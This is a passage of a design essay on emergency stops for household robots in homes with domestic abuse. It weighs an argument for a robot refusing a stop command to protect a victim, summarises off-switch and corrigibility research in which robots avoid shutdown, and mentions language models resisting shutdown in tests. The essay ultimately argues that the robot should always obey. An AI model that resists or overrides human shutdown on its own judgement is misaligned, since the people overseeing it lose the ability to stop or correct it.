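2. Restarting: an adult or a capable teenager may do this at the robot, after checking why it stopped. Anyone it was touching, blocking or following must agree. If that person can't give a clear answer, a carer may let the robot move away from them, but it shouldn't take hold of them again.
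3. Changing the rules: the adults who live with the robot should decide together who may steer it, which rooms it may enter and when outsiders may log in. Anyone who receives care from it should have a say in how it touches them. No setting should let an owner, guardian or maker take away another person's power to halt it.

Under these rules, the child in case A could free the resident but couldn't restart the arm. The person in case D could make the robot let go without having to convince anyone that they understood the risk.

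The partner in case C could stop the robot and refuse to let the owner restart it from work. The rules are weakest here because the owner could come home and frighten the partner into agreeing to a restart, as could also happen with a personal lock.

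## When the person pressing the stop is causing the harm

If anyone beside a robot may stop it, so may the attacker in case B, who wants to prevent it from calling for help. It is tempting to make an exception and let the robot refuse. The argument for this has four premises:

1. The robot is protecting someone.
2. The person pressing the stop means to harm them.
3. The robot can tell that this is happening.
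4. Refusing the stop would do less harm than obeying it.

If all four are true, it is hard to see why the robot should obey.

In *A Broad View on Robot Self-Defense*, Cooney, Shiomi and colleagues (2023) consider robots that would use force to protect a person in their care who can't safely get away from an attacker. They point out that the police may arrive too late, that bystanders have to think of their own safety, and that a robot is replaceable. People they surveyed in Japan and the United States accepted the idea, but the survey covered only the robot's form and its use of force, so it doesn't show that people would accept a robot that ignores its stop button.

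A maker also has to decide before selling the robot whether it can refuse a stop at all, because the maker can't judge each press as it happens. The same software will run in homes where one or more of the premises are false, so an argument that works for case B has to work for all the other homes too.

### Protection that needs a moving body

A phone call, a siren or a recording can continue without the robot's motors. If a stop halts the robot's arms but leaves these running, the attacker in case B gains much less by pressing it, and the robot has no need to refuse. This objection applies to many of the situations that make refusal attractive.

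However, some kinds of protection require movement. A robot could hold a door shut, help an injured person out of the house, or stand in an attacker's way, which Cooney and colleagues list among the things it might do without using force. An emergency stop would end all of these, so refusing a stop could still matter when the robot is protecting someone with its body.

Unfortunately, these are also the situations where a mistake would be worst. Someone in the hallway can't tell by looking whether a robot standing in a bedroom doorway is keeping an attacker out or, as in case C, keeping a victim in.

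### What abusers do with home devices

Household robots are too new for there to be much evidence of abusers misusing them, but abusers already misuse simpler devices. *Internet of Things (IoT) and coercive control*, a page from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, describes coercive control as a pattern of abuse that creates fear and denies a person independence. It gives smart devices as an example of how abusers maintain that control.

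Stephenson, Almansoori and colleagues (2023), in *It's the Equivalent of Feeling Like You're in Jail*, interviewed three victims of abuse through connected devices and 17 advocates who had supported victims. The participants described 39 instances of this abuse. One abuser made the lights flicker so the victim couldn't sleep, and changed the temperature, which raised the energy bill. Another changed the code on a shared smart lock, locking the victim out of the house. A third took over a thermostat, and the victim regained control only after a judge asked for the code at a restraining order hearing. Abuse through cameras was much more common. Abusers watched their partners through cameras the couple had bought together, and some kept their access after moving out.

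The study was small, and most participants were white women in the American Midwest. It shows what abusers do with these devices but does not measure how often they do it.

*Digital abuse by partners and family members* (2026) describes a German survey of 175 professionals from shelters and counselling centres for women, who estimated that roughly half of the clients they had seen over the previous four weeks had suffered abuse through technology. Professionals with an interest in the subject may have been more likely to answer, but the survey's organisers think the figures are more likely to be too low than too high, partly because professionals don't always recognise when an abuser is using technology.

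An abuser can often misuse a device without breaking into it. Stephenson, Almansoori and Emami-Naeini found web pages describing 32 devices that people had used to abuse their partners, and sorted the abuse into four patterns, one of which is using the device as intended. Researchers have also begun to worry about larger machines. In November 2026, Australasian Lawyer's *Connected cars pose domestic and family violence risks, UNSW report warns* reported that researchers at the University of New South Wales were urging carmakers to address the misuse of connected vehicles.

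### Who turns a device off

The person pressing the stop sometimes does mean harm. One abuser in the interviews disconnected the victim's devices to keep the victim from seeking help, which is very close to case B.

But most participants, which in this study means 12 to 15 of the 20, recalled victims who had reset, unplugged, destroyed or otherwise got rid of a device that an abuser was using. Only two interviews included abusers who cut off a victim's access to devices, the internet or the house.

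This comparison is rough because the interviews were about devices that abusers misused. An abuser has little reason to switch off his own camera, but he would have a reason to stop a robot that tried to protect the victim. Even so, pressing the stop during a conflict is weak evidence that someone is the attacker.

Victims may also need to silence a device that seems to protect them. One victim turned off the home alarm's notifications when leaving an abusive partner, so that the partner was less likely to notice the escape. If the alarm's designers had treated this as an attack on a safety system and blocked it, the alarm could have alerted the partner.

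### When the robot is the abuser's tool

In case C, the partner who presses the stop is the person at risk. If the robot is able to refuse a stop command, it could refuse theirs.

The owner could do this without hacking the robot, by describing their partner as violent or confused and saying that the robot is in the doorway for everyone's safety. Abusers already make such claims. An advocate told Stephenson and colleagues about a man who had put cameras around the house and said he was protecting his family. If a robot accepted this kind of story, all four premises would appear true, and it would keep the partner in the bedroom to protect them.

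The owner would also be well placed to give their version of events. Leonie Tanczer, who studies abuse through technology, says in Plutopia News Network's *Leonie Tanczer* that men set up the devices and hold the accounts in most heterosexual households. The robot couldn't rely on accounts to identify the speaker, either. In the German survey, the most common forms of abuse included signing in to the woman's accounts and using her phone, so a message that seemed to come from the victim could be from the abuser.

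Taking control back can be difficult. One victim asked Amazon to separate a video doorbell from an abusive partner's account, and the company said this required the partner's password.

Winkle and Mulvihill (2024), in *Anticipating the Use of Robots in Domestic Abuse*, classify the ways people might use robots to abuse their partners. The University of Bristol's *Exploring Robots and Gendered Harm* describes this work as horizon scanning, so it is a forecast rather than a record of cases. But using a robot to abuse a partner isn't a large step from using a thermostat, and a robot can also follow the person around.

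A defender of refusal could reply that the robot should ignore what its owner says about other people and rely only on what it observes. This would block the easiest form of manipulation, but the robot's decision would then depend on how well it can interpret a fight.

### Telling an attacker from a victim

People often misjudge threats, even with training. *Address Behaviour Vulnerabilities in the Next Generation of Autonomous Robots* (2021) describes a hypothetical police drone that fires a Taser at a woman playing a game with a toy gun, because it mistakes the game for her shooting a man with a rifle. The paper notes that people make such mistakes too, and cites a case in Sweden in which police officers shot dead a disabled man who was carrying a toy gun.

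A robot at home could see one person gripping another's wrists. The person gripping may be attacking, acting in self-defense, or keeping the other from falling. A victim may be shouting while the attacker speaks calmly. A robot that arrives after the first blow may see only the victim hitting back.

*Designing Robots to Help Women* (Cooney, Klasén and Alonso-Fernandez, 2024) reports that Winkle and Mulvihill are wary of using sensors or apps to detect domestic violence, citing earlier research on how digital interventions can promise too much and have unintended consequences. Cooney et al. are more hopeful about robots in general, and suggest that a robot with sensors could make it harder for an abuser to isolate a victim or avoid leaving a record. That would be valuable, but the robot could do it without overriding anyone's stop.

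The best reply is that a household robot would know more than a police officer at the door. It might have spent months with the family and heard the threats before the attack. It also wouldn't have to be right every time, since even an imperfect detector would stop some attackers, but this doesn't settle how accurate it would need to be.

### Fifty-five honest stops for each hostile one

Suppose, as an illustration, that 1 press in 1,000 is hostile. The robot has a detector that catches 90% of hostile presses and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones, and it refuses every press that the detector flags. These are invented figures, and the detector is probably a generous guess. Out of 100,000 presses:

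| | Hostile presses | Honest presses |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 99,900 |
| Robot refuses | 90 | 4,995 |
| Robot obeys | 10 | 94,905 |

The robot refuses about 55 honest stops for each hostile one:

4,995 ÷ 90 ≈ 55

Fewer than 2% of the people the detector refuses are attackers. This is because honest people press the stop far more often than attackers do, not because the detector is especially bad.

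If refusing an honest stop does as much harm as obeying a hostile one, refusing flagged presses reduces harm only when a flagged press is more likely to be hostile than honest. With the same detector, that would require more than 1 press in 19 to be hostile. If hostile presses stayed at 1 in 1,000, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 0.09% of honest presses, instead of 5%.

However, obeying a hostile stop may do more harm than refusing an honest one. Many people will press the stop because the robot is in the way or too noisy, and a refusal would only irritate them. Obeying an attacker could lead to someone's death. If obeying a hostile stop did more than 55 times as much harm as refusing an average honest one, refusing would do less harm overall, even at the original rates.

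This is a good objection, but the detector would be wrong more often during real emergencies. It would look for signs of violence such as screaming, struggling and people hitting the robot, which also happen when the robot is crushing someone's arm. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 honest presses come during a real emergency, and that the detector wrongly flags half of those. The robot would then refuse about 500 people who urgently needed it to stop, in order to resist 90 out of 100 attackers. Attackers could also learn to press the button quietly, so the robot would resist fewer of them.

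In a home with a violent partner, more than 1 in 19 presses could easily be hostile. Refusing a stop is most plausible in a home that a court has ordered an abuser to stay away from. The robot would need to recognise only one person, who has no lawful reason to be there. But that person could still end up pinned under the robot, and the robot could mistake someone else for them. A maker who added this function for these homes would also have to keep abusers from switching it on in other homes. An abuser who can sign in to a victim's accounts might add the victim's face to the list of people whose presses the robot refuses.

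### What a refusal could cost

If a robot refuses an attacker's command to stop, the attacker may turn on the robot or punish the victim for what the robot did. Stephenson and colleagues found that many victims avoided changing even a camera's settings for fear that their abuser would notice and become more violent.

Anyone else who presses the stop and gets no response may fight the robot too. *Grounding Robot Navigation in Self-Defense Law* (2023) examines when American law might justify a person's use of force against a robot that seems threatening, including when both have behaved reasonably. A robot that keeps moving after someone hits its emergency stop would seem threatening to almost anybody. The person may well lose the fight if the robot can lift 154 pounds, as 1X says NEO can.

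A defender of refusal can reply that the victim in case B is already in serious danger, and that obeying the stop might remove their only protection from the attacker. In a single attack, this could be decisive.

But a robot that obeys a hostile stop usually leaves the victim about as badly off as if there had been no robot, while one that refuses an honest stop exposes someone to a danger that wouldn't exist without it. There are exceptions, such as a victim who needs the robot to walk, or who didn't call the police because the robot had started to. Because of these cases, a stop should leave the call running and people should have another way to get help, but it still isn't safe to sell a machine that a trapped person can't stop.

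### The off-switch game

AI researchers have studied a similar problem by asking why a machine would let anyone switch it off. As Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". A machine with a fixed goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, a paper that Russell co-wrote, analyse a robot that wants to do what is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. The robot is considering an action whose value to the human is U, which may be positive or negative. It has three options:

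- Act at once and bypass the switch, which yields U.
- Switch itself off, which yields 0.
- Tell the human what it plans to do, and wait. The human can then allow the action or switch the robot off.

A rational human allows the action when U is positive and switches the robot off when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields either U or 0, whichever is larger. On average, this is at least as good as the better of the other two options:

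E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

E stands for the expected value, or average. Suppose the action has a 60% chance of being worth +10 to the human and a 40% chance of being worth −10:

Acting: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × −10) = 2

Deferring: (0.6 × 10) + (0.4 × 0) = 6

The robot does better by deferring because the human knows something it doesn't and prevents the harmful action. If the robot were certain that its action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting. If the human switched it off at random half the time, waiting would yield only 1, less than acting would.

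The paper gives an example in which deferring would be a mistake. A driverless car is taking a toddler, its only passenger, to preschool. The car's task is clear and the toddler can't judge how well it is driving, so it would be irresponsible to offer the child "a big red off switch".

This seems to conflict with letting the seven-year-old in case A stop the robot. But a car that stops in traffic may cause a crash, and the game leaves out this risk by giving switching off a value of 0. If a robot can stop safely, a child's mistaken press does little harm, and the reason for ignoring the child mostly disappears. The child in case A can also see what is wrong.

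### Adding an attacker to the game

The off-switch game has only one human, and U is the value of the robot's action to that person. The attacker in case B would want the robot to stop, so a robot designed to serve only the person at its switch would have no reason to refuse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues leave the case of a second human to future work.

The following extension is an illustration, not a result from the paper. U now stands for the action's value to the person at risk. The person at the switch is hostile with probability q. A hostile person blocks every helpful action and permits only harmful ones:

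| Person at the switch | Action would help (60%) | Action would harm (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | Allows it: +10 | Stops it: 0 | 6 |
| Hostile | Stops it: 0 | Allows it: −10 | −4 |

Deferring now yields:

6(1 − q) − 4q = 6 − 10q

Acting without asking still yields 2, so deferring is better as long as q, the share of people who are hostile, is below 0.4. If 1 person in 1,000 were hostile, deferring would yield 5.99, so the attackers would hardly affect the average. If half were hostile, deferring would yield only 1, so the robot should ignore the switch.

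Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove something similar for a robot whose uncertainty follows a bell curve. Deferring can't be the robot's best choice if the human is, on average, more likely to switch it off when its action would do more good. This fairly describes the attacker in case B, so the proof does support refusing a stop command from someone the robot knows to be hostile.

The threshold of 0.4 comes from the robot's 40% chance of being wrong about its action. The two numbers are equal whenever the possible benefit and harm are the same size. In that case, a robot that is 95% sure it is helping should stop deferring once there is more than a 5% chance that the person is hostile. This makes sense if the robot's confidence is justified, but a robot that is wrongly sure of itself would follow the same rule and ignore the people trying to correct it.

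### Obeying people who make mistakes

Most people who wrongly press a stop are mistaken rather than hostile. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) examines whether a robot should obey such people. In the paper's model, a human gives a series of orders, some of them wrong. The robot shares the human's goal but has to work out from the orders what the human wants.

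A robot that acts on its best estimate of what the human wants never does worse, on average, than one that always obeys, provided its model of the human is right. It does better when the human makes mistakes, but only by sometimes disobeying.

The result can reverse if the model is wrong. In simulations, a robot with an incomplete list of the things the human might care about obeyed less often than it should have, and could do worse than a robot that simply followed orders. Adding irrelevant items to the list made the robot more obedient, which was a much safer error.

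A household robot might consider tidiness, speed and falls, but not whether someone is afraid of it. If a frightened partner kept stopping it in the hallway, the robot would find no good reason for the stops and might treat them as mistakes.

As a precaution, the researchers also had the robot obey its first ten orders and check whether they fit its model. If they didn't, the robot kept obeying. This worked better than trusting an incomplete model from the start. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. They studied orders in general rather than emergency stops, and they assumed that the human and robot always share the same goal, so their work doesn't cover the attacker in case B.

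Later work makes the case for deferring look more fragile. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the original result to any robot beliefs and any pattern of human error. It shows that the robot's choice depends on just five statistics, though a designer would still have to estimate them for a real family.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) considers a robot that has information the human lacks. Even when the human is perfectly rational and shares the robot's goal, the robot's best strategy is sometimes to avoid shutdown. For example, a robot might have seen a fight in the next room that a visitor at the button hasn't. Letting the two exchange a limited amount of information can make the robot defer less, so a robot that explained itself before obeying wouldn't necessarily be easier to stop.

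A robot may also be able to learn what it needs without the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it might then disable the switch, gather the information, and decide afterwards. *The Veto Variable* (2026) concludes that deference depends on both where the robot gets its information and how well calibrated it is. A home robot with cameras in every room would have many sources besides the human.

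*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows that a programmer's error in a robot's model of what people value can remove the robot's reason to follow a shutdown command. Carey prefers systems that obey under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified module works correctly. An emergency stop wired to a simple safety controller fits that description well. It doesn't depend on the robot being uncertain, understanding the family, or wanting to stop.

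### When a refusal looks like a fault

In tests, some language models have resisted being shut down. Perez warns that a capable enough system could work around a stop. If home robots were allowed to refuse a stop, a robot that ignored its stop button might be protecting someone, misreading the situation, or broken, and people nearby could not easily tell which.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the usual goal of shutdown research as an agent that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor triggers its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job. Anyone can check part of this by pressing the button. The check is much less informative if the robot is allowed to refuse. If it kept moving during an inspection, the maker could say it mistook the inspector for an attacker. If it stopped, the inspector still wouldn't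 know whether it would stop for a screaming teenager.

Wrong refusals would also be far more common than the faults engineers normally worry about. A detector that wrongly flags 5% of honest presses makes the stop fail on 50 of every 1,000. The single circuit in the earlier illustration failed once in 1,000, and engineers would add a second circuit to guard against that.

People near the robot would also have to behave differently if it were allowed to refuse a stop. When a robot that must always obey keeps moving after someone presses the stop, everyone in the room knows that it is faulty and that they should get away. If the robot were allowed to refuse, they might stay to find out why it hasn't stopped.

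## Designs that protect the person at risk without refusing a stop

In case B, a robot can obey the attacker and still help the victim if the stop halts its motors but leaves its call for help running. This is compatible with ISO's exception for other protective functions.

### A call that outlasts the motors

The call needs hardware that the stop doesn't control. When someone presses the button, the safety controller halts the motors, while a separate unit with its own microphone, speaker, battery and mobile connection keeps the call connected. The drawbacks are the cost of the extra parts and a microphone that stays on in someone's home.

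Lifts already work roughly this way, since passengers stuck between floors can still talk to someone outside. According to the equipment supplier Avire, the European standard EN 81-28 requires the emergency phone to be available to anyone trapped, including an engineer on top of the car or in the pit below it. The phone also needs enough backup power for an hour on standby. But the standard doesn't cover phone network failures or weak mobile signals, as the Estonian standards body EVS (2022) explains. A robot in a house with poor reception would have the same problem.

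People also need a way to cancel a mistaken call. The Security Industry Association's *Security System Standard* (2019), a draft revision of an American standard for alarm systems, has a burglar alarm sound for 30 seconds by default before it reports anything. Switching the alarm off in that time prevents the report, and for at least five minutes afterward the user can still send a cancellation. A robot could let people cancel a call with a personal code, but never by pressing the stop button. However, an attacker might force the victim to enter the code.

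### Duress codes

Some alarm systems address this problem with a duress code. *Appropriate Use of Duress Hold up and Panic Alarms*, a leaflet from the police in Louisville, Kentucky, says this code is different from the ones that normally switch an alarm on and off. Entering it sends the monitoring company a silent signal that someone is forcing the user to turn off the alarm.

The Security Industry Association requires manufacturers to leave the duress code off by default. The code must also be unique, so a panel can't create one by adding a digit to the ordinary code. Both rules are meant to prevent accidental duress signals. Hamilton Police, in Canada, warn that users often send one by mixing up the digits of their password, and that many don't know their system has the feature.

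A duress code could also help in case C, where the owner has been using the robot to confine their partner. If the owner comes home and demands that the partner agree to a restart, the partner could enter the duress code, which would restart the robot as usual and silently alert someone the partner had chosen. The robot would have to restart because the owner would suspect something if it stayed still, so the partner would give up some immediate safety for a chance of help. The owner may also have read the manual and demand both codes, having had months to think of this rather than the few minutes a burglar has.

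### How often emergency calls are false

A stop could also send an alert automatically. Many older people wear a pendant with a button that connects them to a call centre, and a robot's stop could do the same. In case D, where a person with dementia stops the robot on the way to the bathroom, an alert could wake a carer. In case A, it could bring an adult to help the child and the trapped resident.

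Experience with cars suggests that sending every alert to the emergency services would be a mistake. Under a European system called eCall, a car phones for help after a crash or when someone presses its SOS button. The table uses Finnish figures from the transport agency Traficom and British figures for 2024 from Reed's *Spoiler Alert* (2025). It also includes a rate that Bavarian control centres reported for automatic emergency calls from devices that detect accidents and falls (Euro Security, *Automatic emergency calls keep control centres on their toes*, 2025).

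| Source | How the call started | Share that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Traficom | All eCalls | About 80% |
| Traficom | Someone pressed the button | Up to 94% |
| Reed | Someone pressed the button | About 75% |
| Reed | The car detected a crash | About 33% |
| Euro Security | A device detected an accident or fall | Over 90% |

The rates aren't strictly comparable. The British ones count a call as false if the operator didn't connect it to an emergency service, and none of the figures is specifically about older people's pendants. But the British figures do show how much the button matters. Over 85% of calls came from it, so the overall share of false calls was roughly:

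(0.85 × 0.75) + (0.15 × 0.33) ≈ 0.69

A robot that called the police after every stop would do even worse. At the made-up rates in the earlier example, out of every 1,000 presses, 1 comes from an attacker and about 10 come from people in other real emergencies, so about 989 of the calls would be unnecessary.

The benefits of eCall also look small so far. Researchers estimated that it prevented about one death in Finland between 2019 and 2023, when few cars had it, and they couldn't identify which accident it was. Reed describes a Swedish study in which automatic calls didn't lead to faster help or better outcomes than ordinary phone calls. However, eCall is most useful on empty roads, where nobody else is likely to phone. An assault behind a closed door is similar because there are unlikely to be witnesses who could call for help.

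Alarm makers reduce false calls by making alarms slightly harder to set off. The Security Industry Association requires two actions to raise an alarm by hand, such as lifting a cover and then pressing a button, and holding down a single button isn't enough. A robot could combine this requirement with the factory rule, so that one press stops it and a second, separate action calls the emergency services. Someone whose hands are trapped could ask for the call by voice.

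The designer must also decide whether the alarm makes a noise. In Maryland, Montgomery County's *Alarm System Installation Standards* require panic alarms to sound and duress alarms to stay silent. Hamilton Police recommend that panic buttons in homes set off a siren and that someone phone the home before sending officers. The siren and the call both help catch mistakes, but in case B the siren would warn the attacker, who might then answer the phone and say everything was fine.

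### Who should get the alert

An automatic report to the police can make things worse for a victim of abuse, even when it is accurate. *Coercive Control Resistant Design*, an IBM guide (Burne James, Franklin and colleagues, 2019), sorts responses to abuse into ignoring it, empowering the victim and controlling the victim. It classes automatic police reports as controlling because they take the decision away from the victim and may escalate the abuse. The IBM team admit they aren't specialists in domestic abuse, but ETSI, a European standards body, takes a similar view in its 2024 guidance on home devices and coercive control, which describes victims as the best judges of how dangerous their attacker is.

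In case B, the robot should ideally call because the victim asked it to, either during the attack or in advance. A victim who never made a plan and can't speak would get no call, which is a serious drawback of leaving the decision to the victim.

A friend or relative may be a better contact than the police. But if alerts went to the account holder by default, the owner in case C would learn within seconds that their partner had stopped the robot. The eSafety Commissioner warns that an abusive person's behaviour may get worse if they learn that the victim is seeking help.

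The robot can't reliably identify who pressed the button on its body, so it can't determine whose contact to alert. That button should alert a contact only if all the adults in the home have agreed on one. A pendant or bedside button can belong to one person and alert someone that person chose privately.

Burne James and colleagues want all users to be notified when someone changes a shared device, so that nobody can secretly manipulate it. But eSafety's *Protecting clients from technology-facilitated abuse* (2025) cautions support workers that changes to a victim's devices may alert the abuser. A reasonable compromise is for the robot to notify everyone when someone changes who may steer it, but send no notification when someone changes a personal contact.

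### A second stop outside the robot

A pendant or bedside button can stop the robot as well as send an alert. The resident in case A can't reach the button on the robot but might be able to press a pendant with their free hand. The partner in case C could stop the robot from behind a closed door. A button on the kitchen wall would be harder to lose than a pendant, but it would help only in the kitchen.

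An extra button adds very little to what the attacker in case B can do, since they can already press the one on the robot. A remote stop is more dangerous. GC News' *eSafety warns smart car features can be misused in domestic violence* reports that abusers have used remote kill switches to keep their partners from driving beyond certain distances. An owner could similarly strand a disabled partner by stopping the robot that helps them move around, which is another reason to let somebody at home clear a remote stop.

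The owner could also hide the pendant or take it away, so a second stop should never be the only one.

### Putting a person down first

A stop that lowers or releases a held person before cutting the power suits cases A and D, but the robot keeps moving for a few more seconds, which may frighten someone who expected it to freeze.

Putting the person down first also has a drawback in case B. If the robot is carrying an injured victim towards the front door, the attacker can make it set them down in the hallway. No design that obeys every stop can prevent this, though the call would still be in progress when the victim reached the floor.

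### A log that shows tampering

Abusers may delete evidence from home devices and then claim to be the victim themselves, as Cadzow (2023), in *Implementing Design Practices with the Goal to Prevent Consumer IoT Enabled Coercive Control*, points out. A tamper-evident log makes changes to the record detectable. Each entry has a digest, a short code that a mathematical function calculates from the entry and from the digest before it:

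digest 5 = hash(entry 5, digest 4)

If the owner changes entry 3, it no longer matches digest 3. Recalculating digest 3 would break the match with digest 4, and so on to the end of the log. Someone with full control of the robot could recalculate them all, so another party, such as the maker, has to keep a copy of the latest digest out of the owner's reach. The owner could still erase the whole log, and the copy would show that something was missing but couldn't restore it.

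In case C, the log might show that the owner's account steered the robot to the bedroom door at 2:10 and that someone stopped it there at 2:14. That record could help the partner convince a court, or a friend who doubted them. ETSI lists gathering evidence among the ways technology can support victims.

But the same log could tell the owner when the partner was at home and which room they were in. Leaving out names wouldn't help much, because in a home with two people, each knows who else could have pressed the button. The robot should therefore log only stops, restarts and remote sessions, without sound or pictures, and delete old entries unless an adult saves them. A log also can't show who started a fight. Cadzow describes abusers deceiving emergency services into accusing the victim, and an abuser could use a robot's alerts and records in the same way.

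### Whose agreement a restart needs

The simplest rule would require whoever pressed the stop to agree before the robot could move again. This works in case C, where the partner presses it. In case A, it would leave the decision to a seven-year-old, although the resident is the one who knows whether the forearm is free. In case B, it would leave the decision to the attacker.

It would be better to ask the person at risk, but the robot can't reliably identify them. Asking anyone it was touching, blocking or following is a workable substitute, since its sensors can detect these things more easily than a motive. The rule still goes wrong if the robot was blocking the attacker, who would then have a veto too.

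A veto, like a personal lock, can also leave a disabled person without help. A short time limit reduces this risk. For example, the veto might expire after 15 minutes unless the person who objected renews it at the robot. The robot wouldn't start moving on its own when the veto expired, but someone who needs care could then restart it by hand for that care only, and it would stay away from the person who objected.

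The hold wouldn't be enough for the partner in case C. To keep the robot away for an eight-hour night, they would have to renew it 32 times:

8 × 60 ÷ 15 = 32

Remote steering should therefore stay off until every adult in the home agrees to allow it again. Until then, the owner could not steer the robot from work, but the robot could still help everyone in the home.

A short hold doesn't solve every problem for a disabled person either. If the attacker presses the button on the robot and walks out, someone who can't leave their bed has no way to release it, even after the veto lapses. They need a way to call another person.

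### How the options perform in the four cases

Nobody appears to have tested these options together on a household robot. ETSI says that good design solutions for coercive control through home devices in general are "largely unknown at this time". The table is therefore a set of predictions:

| Option | Case A: trapped forearm | Case B: attacker stops the robot | Case C: robot confines a partner | Case D: person with dementia |
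|---|---|---|---|---|
| Call continues | An adult can talk to the child | Help may still come | Helps only if someone has started a call | A carer may answer |
| Alert to a chosen contact | Brings an adult | May bring help, or provoke the attacker | Dangerous if it reaches the owner | Wakes a carer |
| Tamper-evident log | Helps to find the fault | May provide evidence later | Shows who steered, but also exposes the partner | Shows how often the person objects |
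| Agreement to restart | Resident decides | Attacker may gain a veto | Blocks a restart from work | May leave the person without help |
| Second stop | Resident may reach it | Adds little for either side | Works from behind a door | Can sit beside the bed |
| Lower or release first | Arm backs away | May put the victim down near the attacker | Little effect unless it is holding the partner | Person gets free without losing support |
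| Short hold | Little effect | Limits the attacker's veto | Too short without a ban on remote steering | Limits the time without help |

Keeping the call running helps the victim in case B the most and has the fewest drawbacks in the other cases. A restart veto helps the partner in case C the most, but it could hurt people in cases B and D, so it needs the most safeguards. In case C, people must also be able to push the stopped robot out of the doorway, or the partner will still be trapped.

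A maker could check some of these predictions before selling the robot. The eSafety Commissioner recommends "abusability" testing, which examines how easily someone can misuse a product. One tester could play the owner in case C and try to find the partner's private contact, while another plays the partner. ETSI suggests basing such roles on research and advises against testing with people who may be experiencing abuse.

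### When the attacker can break the robot

All of this depends on the robot still working. An attacker with a hammer can destroy the call unit, the log and the button together. If the attacker removed the main battery, the call unit would keep running on its own battery, unless the attacker removed that too. Cutting off the home's internet wouldn't end a call over a mobile network, but a jammer or a weak signal might.

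The call centre could treat a call that suddenly goes dead as a reason to send help. This would make smashing the robot less effective, although network faults would also cut off some calls. This response wouldn't help if the attacker broke the robot before the call began.

Protections can also fail with age. Britain's mobile networks are shutting down their 2G and 3G services, which Reed warns could disable eCall in many older cars. A robot's emergency call could fail in the same way while its other functions kept working, so the robot should test the connection regularly and tell the household when a test fails.

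A robot shouldn't be a household's only safeguard. It may be charging in another room when someone needs it, or it may be what they need protection from. ETSI mentions wearable panic alarms that are easy to hide, and stresses that technology doesn't replace support from people. Someone who relies on a robot to get out of bed needs a separate way to reach a carer, and someone living with a violent partner needs a plan that would still work if the robot were destroyed.

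### A specification for a household robot

The following specification is a synthesis of the standards, guidance and cases discussed so far. No standards body has adopted it.

1. Placement: the robot has red latching stop buttons at two heights, so that a child, a standing adult or someone on the floor can reach one.
2. Placement: anyone who receives care from the robot also has a stop of their own, such as a pendant or a bedside button.
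3. Authority: anyone may press any stop, without an account or a reason, and the robot always obeys.
4. Authority: one press halts all dangerous movement. If the robot is touching someone, it first backs away, lowers them or steadies them, within a fixed time limit.
5. Authority: a stop never ends a call for help and never calls the police by itself. Calling them takes a second action or a spoken request.
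6. Reset: remote users can't release a stop that someone made in the home, but someone in the home can clear a remote stop.
7. Reset: an adult or a capable teenager restarts the robot by hand, with the agreement of anyone it was touching, blocking or following.
8. Reset: a refusal to agree lapses after 15 minutes unless the person renews it, but the robot may then only help someone who asks for care. Remote steering stays off until every adult in the home agrees.
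9. Tamper resistance: the stop works without the AI, the app or the internet, and the robot can't move if it detects a fault in the stop.
10. Tamper resistance: the call unit has its own battery and mobile connection, and the log of stops, restarts and remote sessions shows any alteration.

Lines 3 and 9 are closest to factory practice. Several of the others are matters of judgement. The 15 minutes in line 8 is a guess, and a household where someone needs help to breathe or turn over might want a much shorter hold. Under line 5, some victims who can't ask for the police won't get them, in return for fewer false calls and more control for victims. Line 7 sometimes gives an attacker a veto, because otherwise the robot would have to judge the fight to decide who deserved one.

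Line 3 is the most important judgement because it lets the attacker in case B stop the robot every time, so that the resident in case A and the partner in case C can also stop it every time.
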